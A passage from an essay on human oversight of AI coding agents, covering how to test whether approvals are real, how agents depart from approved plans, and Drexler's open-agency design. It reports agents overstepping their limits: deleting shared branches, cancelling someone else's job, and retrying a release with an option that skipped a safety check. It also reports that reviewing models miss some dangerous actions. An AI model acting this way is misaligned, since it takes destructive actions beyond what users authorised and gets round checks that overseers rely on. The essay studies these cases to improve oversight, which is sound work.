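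A manager can also have a good deal of control even if she rejects few plans. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overruled proposals must correct for self-censorship, because planners don't submit what they expect their superior to refuse. Something similar can happen with agents if their instructions include the manager's rules, or if they receive the reasons for earlier refusals. If her rules keep another 100 flawed plans from reaching her, she has stopped 110 plans even though she rejected only ten.

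It is hard to count the plans that human staff kept to themselves. With software, the manager can have the agents plan the same tasks again without her rules, in a test copy where nothing takes effect, and see how many more flawed plans appear. This would measure the effect of the rules separately from the effect of her reading of the plans.

In practice she wouldn't know that 50 plans were flawed. To estimate the number she missed, somebody else would have to reread a sample of the plans she approved, without time pressure. If that person finds four flawed plans in a sample of 100, the best estimate is about 40 among all 990 she approved. But with a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about ten to about 100.

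An auditor can get a more direct answer by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its study. The auditor mixes 20 plans with known faults in with the real ones and counts how many the manager rejects. If she rejects 15, the true share of faulty plans she catches is probably between half and nine-tenths. The auditor must make sure that approving a planted plan has no effect, which Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen.

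The planted errors should also resemble the ones agents make, including some in the small details. A manager who always notices a missing backup may never notice that a program copies last year's customer list. She should know that the auditor plants errors, but not when, since this may give her a reason to keep reading.

Reading times are easier to collect. An average turn in Claude Code produces about 2,400 words of output, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the manager approves a plan of that length after 15 seconds, she hasn't read it. An approval after 20 minutes proves much less, because she may have been on the phone. Reading times can therefore expose rubber-stamping but can't rule it out, particularly once people know they are being timed.

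A colleague could test what she understood by asking her the next day which step was irreversible, what the plan would have done if the copy had failed halfway, and what would have made her refuse. The questions should be about the plan's contents, because people who are asked whether they read something carefully tend to say yes. If she can't answer, the agent made the decision, though her approval may still have been reasonable, for instance because the task was trivial.

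Aghion and Tirole suggest another test of who decides, which is to see whom people in the organisation lobby. If colleagues who want the agents to work differently go to the engineer who maintains the list of allowed commands rather than to the manager, the engineer is probably the one who decides.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Even if the manager reads a plan carefully, the agent may do something else, because an agent usually writes its plan before it knows everything it will find. The plan for the shop's database might say that the agent will copy the records, check them and then delete the old files. If 300 records fail, the agent has to do something the plan doesn't mention.

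Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent began deleting them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A third agent failed a safety check before releasing some software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Each agent was pursuing the goal its user gave it.

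Small risks add up over a long task. A session with four turns and ten actions per turn has 40 actions. If each action had a 1 per cent chance of going beyond the plan, about a third of such sessions would contain at least one action that did.

The reviewing model missed 17 per cent of the 52 real cases, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, because vague approvals are hard to interpret. A user who approves a loosely worded plan may therefore authorise more than she meant to.

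Complaints from users show a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A classifier labelled 43 per cent as overeagerness, the largest category, and 17 per cent as destructive actions. It rated nearly four-fifths of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told, so the collection shows how agents misbehave but can't be used to estimate how often.

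Departures are harder to spot when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from the user, so a step the first agent thought of itself looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has its reviewing model check the instruction at handover and the second agent's actions before the results go back. A commander has the same difficulty when a staff officer gives orders in her name and the battalion can't tell which orders she has seen.

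An approved plan can reduce this problem if it states what the agent may change, what it may not do, and what would require a new approval. The shop's agent might have permission to write to the new database but not to delete anything from the old one. It would need a new approval if more than 1 per cent of the records failed, or if it needed access to a system that the plan didn't name. The software can enforce the limits on writing and deleting as standing rules. The manager would approve the deletion separately, after somebody had checked the copy.

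Afterwards, a program can compare the log of the agent's actions with the plan and list the differences. The list should include departures that turned out well. If the agent had to improvise in 30 of 40 steps, the plan the manager approved determined very little of what it did, even if she is happy with the result.

### Separating the systems that plan, judge and act

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed giving these jobs to different systems. In what he calls an open agency, several models draft different plans for the same goal. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use the criticisms to choose one. Other agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the results and help people revise it. Drexler wants to divide up the work and doesn't require models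 with different abilities, so one capable model could fill all these roles, with different instructions for each.

The main benefit for a hurried decision-maker would be seeing several plans and the main objections to each, instead of a single finished proposal from the system that would carry it out. She could spend her time where the critics disagree. The plan would also exist as a document outside the agents that act on it, which would make it easier to find where they depart from it.

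Codex and Claude Code already separate some of these roles. OpenAI explains that training the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This is a good reason for a separate reviewer, but the reviewer judges one action at a time and has no rival plan to compare with the agent's. It can stop a dangerous command in a poor plan without telling the user that a better plan was available.

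Drexler's proposal also gives the critics a lot of influence. If they reject a plan before the manager sees it, the people who wrote the critics' criteria have partly decided for her. The same happens in a military headquarters when software ranks hundreds of plans by a score.

The critics may also share blind spots. Suppose each of three critics catches 70 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, they catch about 97 per cent between them, but if they all miss the same flaws, they catch only 70 per cent. Three copies of one model with different instructions are probably closer to the second case. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, but he offers an argument and not an experiment, so it is unclear how much independence a developer could achieve.

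Drexler was also writing when language models mostly answered prompts, and he stressed that they did not pursue goals of their own. Developers have since built agents that plan and act in a single run, which is often quicker and more convenient. Drexler accepts that a single agent suits tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving. He recommends the open agency for work like building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning, management and auditing and have time to compare proposals.

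Moving the shop's database is in between. One model might propose copying everything overnight and deleting the old files by morning, and another might propose running both databases for a month. A critic could point out that the shop can't reverse the first plan once the old files are gone, and that the second means paying for storage twice. The manager could then choose between the plans in ten minutes without reading any commands.
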